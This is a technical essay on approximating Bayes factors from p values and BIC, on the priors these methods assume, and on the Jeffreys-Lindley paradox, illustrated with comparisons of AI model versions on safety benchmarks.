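The shortcut is least accurate for very small p values, where it exaggerates the evidence for a difference. At p = 0.001 it gives a BF10 of 17, while the longer large-sample formula gives 11. The longer formula needs only a calculator that can handle exponentials, so readers who have one may as well use it.

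bayestestR's documentation page *Convert p-values to (pseudo) Bayes Factors* warns that the conversion rests on "a vast amount of assumptions", might not be reliable, and is used at the reader's own risk. It recommends bic_to_bf as more accurate. This is good advice if the analyst has the raw data, particularly when the test compares three or more groups, as in the documentation's example of a poor match. But for two model versions, the two functions use nearly the same formula and the same kind of prior, so switching to bic_to_bf removes the shortcut's error without changing the prior.

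A p value reported only as a threshold still limits the Bayes factor. For Young's two best guardrail models, p < 0.001 on 1,445 prompts means that BF10 is at least 5.9. On 400 prompts, "not significant at 0.05" means only that BF01 is between 2.9 and 20. Under this conversion, every non-significant result on a benchmark of that size favours no change by at least 2.9 to 1, even a result with p = 0.051.

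Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor*, extended JAB to tests of several parameters at once. Their formula, eJAB, can be written as

eJAB01 = √n × exp(−½ × (1 − n^(−1/q)) × Q)

where q is the number of parameters under test and Q is the value that a chi-squared variable with q degrees of freedom exceeds with probability p. For two model versions, q is 1 and Q is z². The only difference from the large-sample form is then the factor 1 − 1/n, which corrects for using the data twice, once to centre the prior and once to test H1. It matters in tiny samples. Aust and colleagues calculate that with 10 observations and p = 0.005, the correction lowers BF10 from 16.3 to 11.0. With 400 prompts it changes the running example's result by less than 1%.

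Velidi and colleagues also prove that eJAB converges on the correct hypothesis as the sample grows, under two conditions. The p values must be spread evenly between 0 and 1 when H0 is true, at least in large samples, and must shrink fast enough to overcome √n when H1 is true. An exact McNemar test on a few discordant pairs doesn't meet the first condition because it can produce only a few distinct p values.

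They then applied eJAB to 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical trials. Of the 30,790 results that were significant at the 0.05 level, 4,088 had an eJAB01 above 1, so about one in eight significant results favoured the null hypothesis, as the running example does. In 487 cases, eJAB01 was above 3. One trial found that a reminder on a patient portal increased vaccinations, with p = 0.0026, but eJAB01 was 1.07 because the trial was large.

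Velidi and colleagues call the 4,088 results candidate type I errors (findings of an effect where there is none). They point out that the share of results with p below a threshold but eJAB01 above 1 stays close to that threshold over a wide range of thresholds, as it would for false positives. This pattern is suggestive for the collection as a whole but is a weak basis for dismissing any single finding. A small real effect in a large trial produces the same combination of a low p and an eJAB01 above 1, as would a modest real improvement on a large safety benchmark.

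### Checks against fuller calculations

Faulkenberry (2018) tested the F formula on simulated experiments with a 2 × 3 design, in which two factors with two and three levels make six groups. Nine simulations of 1,000 data sets each combined three group sizes (20, 50 and 80) with three effect sizes, one of them zero. For every data set, Faulkenberry compared the formula with the R package BayesFactor, which works from the raw data. With groups of 50, the two methods favoured the same hypothesis at least 98.4% of the time for the first factor, 92.7% for the second and 97% for the interaction.

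Favouring the same hypothesis is a lenient standard, since Bayes factors of 1.1 and 100 would count as agreeing. The 2017 paper also gives the sizes of the Bayes factors for the interaction. When there was no true effect, the median BF01 was about 15 by both methods. With the largest effects, the median BF10 was 37 by the formula and 21 by the package. The formula tended to overstate evidence for a difference, but not by enough to change most readers' conclusions.

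The overstatement can be worse in small samples. Faulkenberry's 2020 paper works through an experiment with 18 measurements in three groups, for which the formula gives a BF10 of 23. The p value is 0.0066, and a bound by Sellke and colleagues limits BF10 to

BF10 ≤ −1/(e × p × ln p)

for a wide class of priors. Here the limit is 11, less than half of what the formula gave. The same bound is a handy check on a developer's claim. For the running example's p value of 0.034 it is 3.2, so no prior in that class could turn the result into more than modest evidence of an improvement.

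Instead of simulating data, Aust and colleagues used 704 t tests that other researchers had collected from psychology papers. They compared JAB with the JZS Bayes factor, a common default for t tests. They gave JAB the same prior as JZS, a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much heavier tails. Jeffreys had written that an error of up to a factor of 3 in a Bayes factor seldom matters, and they adopted this as their margin. JAB's error exceeded this margin only in very small samples, where JAB understated strong evidence for a difference.

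Their second data set, 39 published comparisons of two proportions, is closer to a safety benchmark. They converted these comparisons with two priors. One makes every value of each proportion from 0% to 100% equally plausible, and the other is a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds ratio. JAB was again close to the fuller calculation under both priors. However, the comparisons were between independent groups, so the check does not cover two model versions answering the same prompts.

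Velidi and colleagues ran the broadest set of checks, with 12 simulation studies covering ten statistical tests. They generated 5,000 data sets for each setting, with no effect or with a small, medium or large one. Nine of the studies compared eJAB with another Bayes factor. In seven of these, the researchers computed the other Bayes factor by random sampling and gave it the same prior as eJAB, so that any gap would reflect the approximation alone. The two matched closely. The main exception was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, which safety graders usually produce. There, eJAB somewhat understated the evidence when the data favoured an effect. The plain BIC conversion also did well for tests of a single parameter, but was sometimes badly wrong for tests of several.

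These checks all concern the calculation. In each, the fuller Bayes factor used a prior about as vague as the formula's, and often the same one, so the agreement is no reason to think that a vague prior suits a comparison between two releases of a model. A narrower prior can change the answer a good deal. If changes of around 5 points are typical under H1, as in the earlier table's bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, BF01 for the running example drops from 2.1 to 0.45, which favours a change by 2.2 to 1. For the two guardrail models in OSGuard, it drops from 11 to 1.3, and most of the evidence that they perform equally well disappears.

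## The prior that BIC assumes without stating it

BIC has a built-in prior, a bell curve as wide as the scatter of the individual scores. In the running example, its standard deviation is 28 percentage points, over nine times the observed improvement of 3 points. Some researchers like the BIC conversion because they don't have to specify a prior. Magris and Iosifidis (2021), in *Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing*, use it to test whether shocks to exchange rates persist, and they list the absence of a prior among its advantages.

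### How the prior drops out

The √n penalty in the BIC formula comes from a calculation known as the Laplace approximation. Raftery works through it for any number of parameters, but one is enough to show what happens to the prior. Here the parameter is δ, the true difference between the two versions. (The scatter of the scores is also unknown, but both hypotheses have to estimate it, so its contribution roughly cancels.)

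The probability of the data under H1 is an average over all the differences that the prior allows:

P(data | H1) = ∫ P(data | δ) × g(δ) dδ

where g(δ) is the height of the prior at δ. With hundreds of prompts, the product inside the integral has a single narrow peak, and the approximation finds the area under it in three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the product and expand it around the peak. The slope at a peak is zero, so close to the top the logarithm is an upside-down parabola.
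2. Undo the logarithm, which turns the parabola into a bell curve. The area under a bell curve is its height times √(2π) times its standard deviation.
3. Put the peak at the observed difference, d, and use the standard error, σ/√n, as the standard deviation of the curve. Both are nearly right when there is plenty of data.

As before, σ is the standard deviation of a single change score and L is the maximised likelihood. The result is

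P(data | H1) ≈ L × g(d) × √(2π) × σ/√n

or, in logarithms,

ln P(data | H1) ≈ ln L − ½ ln n + [ln g(d) + ln σ + ½ ln 2π]

BIC keeps the first two terms and drops everything in the square brackets. As prompts are added, ln L changes in proportion to n and ln n grows slowly, while the bracket settles at a fixed value, so the first two terms eventually dominate. The prior appears only in the bracket, as g(d), so BIC drops it along with the constants.

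This was reasonable for Schwarz's purpose. Berger (2012), in *Lecture 7*, explains that Schwarz justified BIC mainly on the grounds that it selects the correct model as the amount of data grows without limit, and constants don't affect that. But a safety report uses a fixed number of prompts, and its readers want to know how strong the evidence is, so a constant that multiplies the Bayes factor by five matters a great deal.

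The size of the discarded constant depends on the prior. For a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the bracket in the running example is −2.52 + 3.34 + 0.92, or 1.74. BIC therefore understates the probability of the data under H1 by a factor of exp(1.74), or 5.7. Dividing BIC's BF01 of 2.1 by 5.7 gives a corrected BF01 of about 0.37, which favours a change.

Raftery acknowledges that for a general prior this error doesn't vanish even with infinite data. It shrinks only as a proportion of the logarithm of the probability, which is enough for BIC to choose the right hypothesis eventually. Suppose the two versions had identical scores on 400 prompts, with the same scatter as in the running example. BIC would give a BF01 of 20, while the 3-point prior would give 2.4. On 40,000 prompts the figures would be 200 and 21. Both Bayes factors would then strongly favour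 no change, but they would still differ by a factor of about nine.

Nearly all the error comes from dropping the bracket. The Laplace approximation itself is rarely the problem. Berger cites a rule of thumb from Kass and Raftery (1995) that fewer than five observations per parameter is worrying and more than 20 is fine for ordinary problems. A benchmark with 400 prompts easily meets that standard if enough of the prompts are discordant.

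### A prior worth one observation

Dropping the bracket adds no error if the prior is a bell curve centred on the observed difference, with standard deviation σ. The height of that curve at its centre is 1/(√(2π) × σ), and when g(d) equals this value, the three discarded terms cancel exactly.

This is the unit-information prior. The standard error from n prompts is σ/√n, so an estimate from one prompt would have a standard error of σ, and the prior is equally vague. Raftery credits the statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman with pointing out the connection to BIC. The only errors left come from the three steps above. The largest, from the third step, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves it.

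BIC is therefore a good approximation to a Bayes factor with this prior. Raftery considers the prior reasonable when, as is common, the analyst has only a little prior information.

BIC's implicit prior is centred on the observed difference, so nobody could have written it down before seeing the data. The simplest form of JAB shares this prior, which Aust and colleagues call a "pseudoprior". Using the data twice in this way favours H1, because the prior is highest at the observed difference. Berger likewise notes that this prior arguably favours complex models too much.

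In the running example, the prior's centre hardly matters. Moving it from the observed 3 points to zero raises BF01 from 2.07 to 2.08, because the prior is so wide that it is almost flat between the two. The centre matters much more for narrow priors. A prior with a standard deviation of 3 points gives a BF10 of 2.7 if centred on zero and 4.1 if centred on the observed difference. An analyst who replaces BIC's prior with a narrower one should therefore also centre it on zero.

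### What the prior means in percentage points

If we centre BIC's 28-point prior on zero, it gives an 8% chance to a true change of less than 3 points in either direction, a 72% chance to one of more than 10, and a 32% chance to one of more than 28. The old version fails on about 8% of prompts, so its harmful rate can't fall by more than about 8 points, yet the prior gives a 39% chance to a larger fall. A rise of 28 points would take the rate from 8% to 36%, when the company's releases usually differ by only a few points.

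BIC's prior treats a shift of about one standard deviation as typical. That looks less strange in psychology, where many BIC users work, because a psychological treatment can sometimes move people's scores that far. On a safety benchmark, most prompts get the same mark from both versions, but those that change switch completely between harmless and harmful. The standard deviation of the change scores is therefore large compared with any likely average change. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, but here it would be a change of 5.6 points. The observed improvement of 3 points is only 0.11 standard deviations.

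### A Bayes factor with a stated prior

Choosing a prior explicitly takes little extra work. The simplest option is a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation, τ (tau), is the size of change the analyst considers typical if the versions do differ. The analyst could instead use, for example, a curve with heavier tails or a prior that allows changes in only one direction, but the bell curve has a short formula.

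Under H0, only sampling noise separates the observed difference from zero, so it follows a bell curve with standard deviation SE. Under H1 there is also a true difference. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add, and the observed difference follows a wider curve with standard deviation √(τ² + SE²). BF01 is the height of the first curve at the observed difference divided by the height of the second:

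BF01 = √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²))

The first factor penalises H1 for spreading its predictions over a wider range. The second falls as the observed difference moves away from zero. Aust and colleagues give a version of this formula that allows any centre. Spitzner gives one for data with a standard deviation of 1, where the unit-information prior has τ = 1. When τ equals σ and n is large, the formula becomes √n × exp(−z²/2), which is the BIC conversion.

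In the running example, SE is 1.41 points and z is 2.13. With τ = 3 points, τ²/SE² is 4.5. The first factor is √5.5, or 2.35, and the second is exp(−2.27 × 0.82), or 0.156. Their product is a BF01 of 0.37, which is equivalent to a BF10 of 2.7.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of τ. It also includes OSGuard's comparison of two guardrail models, where SE is 3.16 points and z is 0.98.

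| τ (points) | BF01, running example | BF01, OSGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 28 (BIC's prior for the running example) | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 57 (BIC's prior for OSGuard) | 4.2 | 11 |

If τ is very small, H1 predicts almost the same data as H0 and the Bayes factor is close to 1. In the running example, widening the prior at first raises BF10, because a 3-point improvement becomes more probable under H1. BF10 peaks at 2.8, when τ is about 2.6 points. It then falls, because H1 puts more of its probability on changes much larger than 3 points. It is back to 1 when τ is about 13 points, and all wider priors favour no change.

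On Raftery's scale, a BF10 of 2.7 and a BF01 of 2.1 both count as weak evidence, so with either prior, four hundred prompts can't settle whether the new version is safer. But a report that gives only the direction of the evidence can mislead. A developer who used BIC could truthfully write that the data favour "no change", even though the result favours a change under every τ up to 13 points.

A reader who doesn't want to choose τ can still calculate the best possible case for a difference. If z is above 1, the largest BF10 that any bell-curve prior centred on zero can produce is

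exp((z² − 1)/2) ÷ z

Aust and colleagues give this limit as 2.1 at p = 0.05, 6.5 at p = 0.01 and 41 at p = 0.001. If a developer claims strong evidence of an improvement from p = 0.04, no choice of τ will support that claim.

In the OSGuard comparison, z is below 1, so the Bayes factor doesn't favour a difference at any value of τ. But the support for equal performance ranges from almost none to a BF01 of 11, depending on how large a difference we expected. To get 11, we have to assume that two leading models typically differ by 57 points in accuracy on the same task.

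Aust and colleagues also describe a shortcut for changing the prior, which is to multiply the JAB by the old prior's height at the observed difference and divide by the new prior's height there. In the running example with τ = 3, this turns 2.07 into 0.36, close to the 0.37 from the full formula. But the shortcut assumes that the prior is wide compared with the standard error. For OSGuard with τ = 1, it gives a BF01 of 24 when the correct answer is 1.0. The observed difference of 3.1 points is far out in the tail of that narrow prior, and the shortcut treats it as the true difference, although it could easily be mostly noise. Aust and colleagues warn of this bias, and the full formula takes hardly any longer to use.

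### The dispute over BIC's prior

Statisticians and sociologists argued about this prior in the 1990s, after Raftery recommended BIC to social scientists. The journal *Sociological Methods & Research* devoted much of a 1999 issue to the debate. In the lead article, *A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, Weakliem (1999) made two objections.

One objection to BIC is that its Bayes factor may be far from the one an observer would get with a prior they considered appropriate. The running example shows how large the difference can be.

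Weakliem also objected that anyone trying to reproduce BIC's answers with their own prior would have to keep changing it to suit the data and the hypothesis. Paired safety results have this problem. Suppose again that harmful responses fall from 32 to 20 on 400 prompts. If the two versions fail on entirely different prompts, there are 52 discordant pairs and BIC's prior has a standard deviation of 36 points. If the new version fails only where the old one did, there are 12 discordant pairs and the standard deviation is 17 points. The overlap should affect the standard error, because it determines how noisy the comparison is, but it's hard to see why it should double the size of the change we expected from retraining. Weakliem concluded that BIC tends to favour overly simple models, which in a comparison of two versions means favouring H0.

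Firth and Kuha (1999), in *Comments on "A Critique of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection"*, supported the critique and defended a continuing role for significance tests. Xie, another contributor, observed that BIC's drawbacks come from the same features as its virtues. Because BIC gives everyone the same answer, it can't take account of what a particular analyst knows.

Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin, who had already criticised Raftery's proposals in 1995, also took part. In *Avoiding Model Selection in Bayesian Social Research*, they agreed that conventional tests fail when a data set is so large that the tests reject every simple model. But they thought BIC aimed at the wrong target and hit the right one "only by serendipity", and they denied that using real-world knowledge was cheating. When Gelman (2016) returned to the subject in a blog post, one commenter complained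 that graduate students still treated BIC as "some kind of magic ritual".

Raftery replied in the 1999 issue that BIC provides a baseline. If BIC doesn't support H1 but an analysis with a chosen prior does, the difference must come from that prior, which the analyst should be prepared to defend. Raftery had already written in 1995 that analysts should, in principle, specify the prior carefully and check how sensitive the result is to it. Raftery (1996) then proposed a more accurate approximation for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and a set of explicit priors for cases with little prior information.

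Later work also made the prior explicit, but not necessarily narrower. *Prior-based Bayesian Information Criterion (PBIC)* (Bayarri, Berger and colleagues, 2017) applies the Laplace approximation only to the likelihood and then averages over a stated prior. In the version from Berger's 2012 lecture, that prior has heavy tails and is centred on zero, which avoids using the data twice. But its width still comes from the information in one observation. For the running example, the lecture's formula gives a BF01 of 2.9, which favours no change slightly more than BIC does.

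### Which side is right about successive model versions

Raftery's reply is mathematically correct, and it is useful because it shows what people disagree about. Under a bell-curve prior centred on zero, the data in the running example favour a change if we expect typical changes to be smaller than about 13 points, and favour no change if we expect larger ones. Readers can judge which expectation is more plausible without knowing any statistics.

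For two successive releases of the same model, I would expect most of them to choose the smaller figure.

The critics have the better case here, because a developer knows a good deal about how far its scores usually move. In the OpenAI comparisons described earlier, the unsafe share rose by 7.7 points on hate in one release, and by 5.7 and then 3.7 points on extremism in two releases. These were among the more noticeable changes, and sampling noise probably exaggerated some of them. They don't establish a value for τ, and the 3 points used here is an assumption. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact value, since the running example favours a change by 1.6 to 1 even with τ = 8 points.

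A wide prior makes more sense when large changes are realistic. Examples include comparing a model before and after its first safety training, or testing a new model on jailbreaks that the developer built by attacking its older models, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. If the old version fails on half of those jailbreaks, a new version could plausibly improve by 20 or 30 points, so BIC's prior is a fair starting point.

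BIC's baseline is objective in that everyone who uses it gets the same number, but it tends to favor developers over their critics. Its wide prior makes "no change" look better supported, and developers usually want to show no change when a new version might be less safe.

The same bias makes BIC more trustworthy when it favours a difference. If BF10 is above 1 with the unit-information prior centred on zero, it is also above 1 with any narrower bell curve centred there. If the new version in the running example had failed only on prompts that the old one also failed, BIC would give a BF10 of roughly 22, and a 3-point prior would raise it to about 80. When BIC favours no change, a narrower prior may weaken the result, as in OSGuard, or reverse it, as in the running example. A reader should therefore recalculate the Bayes factor with a realistic τ before accepting BIC's support for a claim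 that two versions are equally safe.

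## How benchmark size shifts the result towards no difference

With the BIC conversion, the z statistic must be larger on a larger benchmark before the Bayes factor favours a change. The threshold is 2.15 for 100 prompts and 3.03 for 10,000, whereas a significance test at the 0.05 level uses 1.96 for both. In the running example, z is 2.13 on 400 prompts, where the BIC threshold is 2.45. The result is therefore significant, but the Bayes factor favours no change.

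### The break-even value

The break-even value is the test statistic at which a Bayes factor equals 1 and favours neither hypothesis. For the BIC conversion, setting √n × exp(−z²/2) equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives z² = ln n, so

|z| = √(ln n)

Dividing this by √n gives a difference of √(ln n / n) standard deviations of a single change score. The table also gives the difference in percentage points, using the running example's standard deviation of 28 points.

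| Prompts | Break-even z | p value at break-even | Difference at break-even (standard deviations) | Difference at break-even (points) | BF01 when z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.032 | 0.215 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 2.45 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 0.009 | 0.083 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.03 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.9 | 14.7 |

The last column shows a result that only just reaches significance. It is close to neutral on 100 prompts, but on 10,000 it counts as evidence for no change, at nearly 15 to 1.

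The significance test and BIC can disagree in either direction. Below 47 prompts, the break-even value is under 1.96, so BIC favours a change for some results that are not significant. With 47 or more prompts, it favours no change for some significant results. With 400 prompts and a 28-point standard deviation, an improvement is significant from 2.8 points, but BIC favours a change only from 3.5. The running example's improvement of 3.0 points is therefore significant, although BIC favours no change. Velidi and colleagues derive nearly the same bounds for the clinical results they flag as candidate type I errors.

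A narrower prior lowers the break-even value, but the value still rises with the number of prompts. With the 3-point prior used earlier, it is 1.4 for 400 prompts and 2.2 for 10,000.

### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Suppose a grader reads the old and new versions' answers to every prompt and picks the safer one, with no ties. H0 is that the new version wins half the time in the long run. Under H1, every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. The new version wins 220 times (55%) on a benchmark of 400 prompts and 5,098 times (51%) on one of 10,000. The p value is about 0.05 in both cases.

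Under this H1, every possible number of wins has the same probability, as in the earlier example of five coin tosses. With 400 prompts there are 401 possible counts, so 220 wins has a probability of 1/401. Under H0, the probability of 220 wins is 0.0054, the same as that of 220 heads in 400 tosses of a fair coin. Dividing the H0 probability by the H1 probability gives a BF01 of 2.17. For the larger benchmark, the probabilities are 1/10,001 under H1 and 0.00117 under H0, so BF01 is 11.69.

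The same p value comes with much stronger evidence for no difference on a larger benchmark. A p value of 0.05 is a fixed number of standard errors from H0, and the standard error shrinks as prompts are added. On 10,000 prompts, a result at p = 0.05 is only about one percentage point from an even split. Under H1, the true winning rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so a result this close to 50% would be unlikely. The result isn't especially likely under H0 either, but it is more likely than under H1.

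This conflict is known as the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, explain that for any significance level above zero and any continuous prior for H1, subject to some technical conditions, there is a data set for which the significance test rejects H0 while the Bayes factor supports H0.

Dennis Lindley made the paradox famous in 1957 with a hypothetical result that is significant at the 5% level but leaves H0 with a 95% probability. With the BIC conversion and even prior odds, a benchmark would need about 17,000 prompts to produce such a result. Lindley concluded that 5% in today's small sample "does not mean the same as 5% in to-morrow's large one".

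Harold Jeffreys derived the same conflict in 1935, in an article whose first example was a comparison of two proportions. If two separate sets of 400 prompts produced 32 and 20 harmful responses, Jeffreys's large-sample formula would give a BF01 of 5.2. Quadrupling both sets while keeping the overall harmful rate and the test statistic the same would double the BF01. Wagenmakers and Ly show that Jeffreys considered this dependence on sample size desirable and thought no sensible measure of evidence could rest on a fixed multiple of the standard error.

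The reversal can happen at smaller p values too. Aust and colleagues calculate that p = 0.01 favours an effect by 3.65 to 1 with 50 observations but favours no effect by 3.63 to 1 with 10,000. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) cites a test for extrasensory perception in which the p value was well below 0.01 but the Bayes factor favoured the null hypothesis by 12 to 1.

The Bayes factor itself depends on sample size, and it doesn't include the prior odds, so the paradox doesn't come from giving H0 too much credit at the outset, for example by starting from even odds. At z = 1.96, the best-fitting difference makes the data 6.8 times as probable as H0 does, on a benchmark of any size. The dependence on n comes entirely from √n, which penalizes H1 for spreading its predictions over differences that the data rule out. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High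 Energy Physics* (2013) calls this penalty the "Ockham factor", after the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and notes that it does not arise from the prior probability of H0.

The paradox doesn't require a point null either. Wagenmakers and Ly show that it appears whenever H0's prior is more tightly concentrated around zero than H1's. But the conflict is milder when H0 isn't a single point. Suppose H0 allows true changes with a standard deviation of half a point and H1 has BIC's 28-point prior. For a result at p = 0.05, BF01 levels off at about 56 as the benchmark grows, whereas with a point null it would increase without limit.

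Some statisticians take the paradox as a reason to distrust Bayes factors altogether, or to report only an estimate with an interval. Jeffreys seems right that a given p value is weaker evidence for a change when it comes from more prompts. But his argument doesn't justify BIC's particular threshold, which depends on the prior.

### More prompts and a real difference

The paradox holds the p value, and so the test statistic, fixed while the benchmark grows. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that when two versions really differ, the test statistic can't stay at one finite value for every sample size. The observed difference settles near the true one while the standard error keeps shrinking, so z grows roughly in proportion to √n. The break-even value grows only as √(ln n), so z eventually overtakes it.

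The benchmark size at which this happens depends on the size of the difference. The next table gives the BIC approximation of BF01 when the observed difference equals the true one, again with a standard deviation of 28 points.

| Prompts | BF01, 3-point difference | BF01, 1-point difference | BF01, no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 16 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 17 | 32 |
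| 10,000 | below 0.001 | 0.19 | 100 |

If the observed difference is 3 points, the Bayes factor is 1 at about 560 prompts, meaning the evidence favours neither a difference nor no difference. At 1,000 prompts, the evidence favours a difference by 9 to 1, and at 10,000 it is overwhelming.

The 1-point column is more troubling because adding prompts at first strengthens the wrong conclusion. BF01 climbs to about 17 at around 800 prompts, then falls, but doesn't return to 1 until about 7,000. The observed difference would vary around the true difference of 1 point, so even with 7,000 prompts BIC would favour no change about half the time. For a half-point difference, BF01 doesn't return to 1 until about 33,000 prompts.

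This pattern follows from the formula BF01 = √n × exp(−nδ²/2), where n is the number of prompts and δ is the difference between the models, measured in standard deviations. BF01 rises at first because the square root dominates, then peaks at n = 1/δ², where z is 1. Halving the difference doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the number of prompts needed to reach it.

If a 1-point change is negligible, "no change" is a reasonable summary. But if the old version gives harmful responses to 8% of prompts, a 1-point rise increases the number of harmful responses by an eighth. A developer who measured that increase on 1,000 prompts could still report a Bayes factor of 17 for "no change".

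Velidi and colleagues' proof that eJAB converges on the right hypothesis doesn't help much here, because it applies to a true difference that stays fixed as the sample grows. In their simulations of a one-sample t test, one of the proof's conditions failed when the true difference shrank in proportion to 1/√n. A developer could be in a similar position if it enlarges its benchmark while its releases become more alike. The z statistic could then stay about the same from one release to the next while BIC's support for "no change" grows each time.

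### What identical scores show

When both versions get the same score, BIC's BF01 reaches its maximum of √n. With 400 prompts, that maximum is 20, the boundary between "positive" and "strong" evidence on Raftery's scale. Aust and colleagues recommend using the maximum as a reference point for planning studies and for judging claims that an effect is absent.

A Bayes factor of 20 in favour of H0 can still leave a small deterioration plausible. With the running example's scatter, the 95% interval around a zero difference runs from 2.8 points worse to 2.8 points better, which includes a 1-point worsening. Comparing H0 with a true worsening of exactly 1 point gives a Bayes factor of only 1.3, so the data are only slightly more probable under H0. For a 3-point worsening, the Bayes factor is 9.6.

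The Bayes factor of 20 therefore comes mostly from ruling out shifts of 10 or 20 points, which were never likely. A developer with this result could fairly claim that there was no large change, but calling it strong evidence that safety is unchanged would go too far.

Suppose a benchmark has nine prompts, and the new version fixes one failure and introduces another. BF01 is √9, or 3, which already reaches the "positive" range, even though the 95% interval for the difference in failure rates extends more than 30 percentage points in either direction.

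Using more prompts solves this problem, and faster than the Bayes factor suggests. With identical scores on 10,000 prompts, BIC's BF01 is 100, only five times as high as before. But the interval has narrowed to about half a point either side of zero, and the data are now about 540 times as probable under H0 as under a 1-point worsening. Publishing the interval alongside the Bayes factor lets readers see which changes the benchmark has ruled out.

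### The sizes of current safety benchmarks

Most of the widely used public benchmarks for AI safety contain a few hundred prompts. The sizes below come from Kaur, and the other columns show the BIC conversion for two model versions that both answer every prompt.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prompts | Break-even z | BF01 at p = 0.05 | BF01 for identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (safe prompts) | Needless refusals | 250 | 2.35 | 2.3 | 16 |
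| StrongREJECT | Harmful requests | 313 | 2.40 | 2.6 | 18 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 2.45 | 2.9 | 20 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 2.50 | 3.3 | 23 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | Multiple-choice safety questions | 2,100 | 2.77 | 6.7 | 46 |

At these sizes, BIC favours no change by between 2 and 7 to 1 when a result only just reaches significance. On Raftery's scale, the same p value gives weak evidence for no change on HarmBench and positive evidence on AdvBench, although the benchmarks differ by only 120 prompts.

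Developers' own tests vary more in size. OpenAI's extremism set for GPT-5.5 Instant probably has 53 prompts, while its simulation for GPT-6 Astra has more than 54,000 coding tasks. If each task counts as one observation, a deterioration on the simulation with p = 0.05 would give a BF01 of 34 in favour of no change.

The small public benchmarks are also poor at detecting changes in uncommon harms, and BIC needs even more prompts than a significance test. Kaur calculates that a two-sided significance test needs about 4,670 prompts per version, in separate samples, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. BIC would need about 8,900 prompts per version to have the same chance of favouring a change even slightly, taking n as the number per version.

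The same figures apply if the harm rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%. With 2,100 prompts per version, the size of the largest benchmark in the table, BIC would favour no change about four times in five. A BF01 above 1 from a comparison of this size is therefore very weak evidence about whether the rate doubled.

### Tests with several degrees of freedom

The shift towards no difference becomes extreme when one test covers several differences at once. Suppose two versions answer the same 450 prompts, 45 in each of ten categories of harm. An unchanged average can hide a deterioration in one category, so an analyst tests H0, that the true change is equal in all ten categories, against H1, which lets the changes differ. H1 has nine extra parameters, so the result is an F statistic with 9 and 440 degrees of freedom.

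With plenty of data, multiplying F by its first degrees of freedom, q, gives approximately a chi-squared statistic, Q. BIC charges a factor of √n for each extra parameter, so the large-sample form becomes

BF01 ≈ n^(q/2) × exp(−Q/2)

and the break-even value of Q is q × ln n. For nine parameters and 450 prompts, that is 9 × 6.11, or 55. The conventional threshold for significance at the 0.05 level is 16.9. If the changes really were equal in all ten categories, a chi-squared of 55 or more would turn up about once in 80 million tests. A result exactly at the significance threshold gives a BF01 of roughly 180 million in favour of equal changes.

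The problem is already visible with three degrees of freedom. *Estimating Bayes factors from minimal summary statistics* (2019) works through a hypothetical experiment with four groups of 25 observations, for which F(3, 96) is 2.76 and p is 0.046. BIC gives a BF01 of almost 16, but it would give about 1.4 for a comparison of two groups with the same p value and total number of observations.

The implicit prior explains why. In the ten-category example, each category's average change has a standard error of 28/√45, or 4.2 points. BIC's prior has a standard deviation √450 times as large, which is 89 points. It thus assumes that the change in a typical category differs from the overall change by 89 points, when no harmful rate can move by more than 100. (Putting 45 into the formula, the number of prompts in each category, would still leave the break-even value at 34. The choice of n is a separate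 question.)

Velidi and colleagues designed eJAB partly to deal with this. Its penalty is √n in total, however many parameters the test has, and its break-even value is

Q = ln n ÷ (1 − n^(−1/q))

With nine parameters and 450 prompts, eJAB favours a difference once the test statistic exceeds 12.4, which is well below the significance threshold and equivalent to a p value of 0.19. When H0 is true, eJAB would therefore favour a difference in about 19% of such tests.

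The "marked severe discrepancies" that Velidi and colleagues found between BIC and fuller Bayes factors in tests of several parameters are weaker evidence against BIC than they sound. For analysis of variance, the fuller Bayes factors used eJAB's prior, so BIC would have disagreed with them even if its calculation had been perfect. For chi-squared tests, BIC was compared with a type of Bayes factor that can never favour H0, so the two were bound to disagree whenever the data favoured H0. Faulkenberry's simulations compared BIC with a standard software package, and for an interaction with two degrees of freedom the typical Bayes factors were much closer.

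The reported accuracy checks also covered only two and four degrees of freedom. Whether eJAB is a good choice for nine depends on its prior. The prior is a multivariate normal distribution centred on the observed differences, with a variance n^(1/q) times the sampling variance. For one parameter, this is the unit-information prior. For nine parameters and 450 prompts, the multiplier is only 1.97, so the prior's standard deviation is 1.4 standard errors, or 5.9 points for each category.

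That width is far more believable than 89 points, but it shrinks as the benchmark grows. With 4,500 prompts in the same ten categories it would be 2.1 points, and with 45,000 it would be 0.8, even though running more prompts is no reason to expect the changes to vary less.

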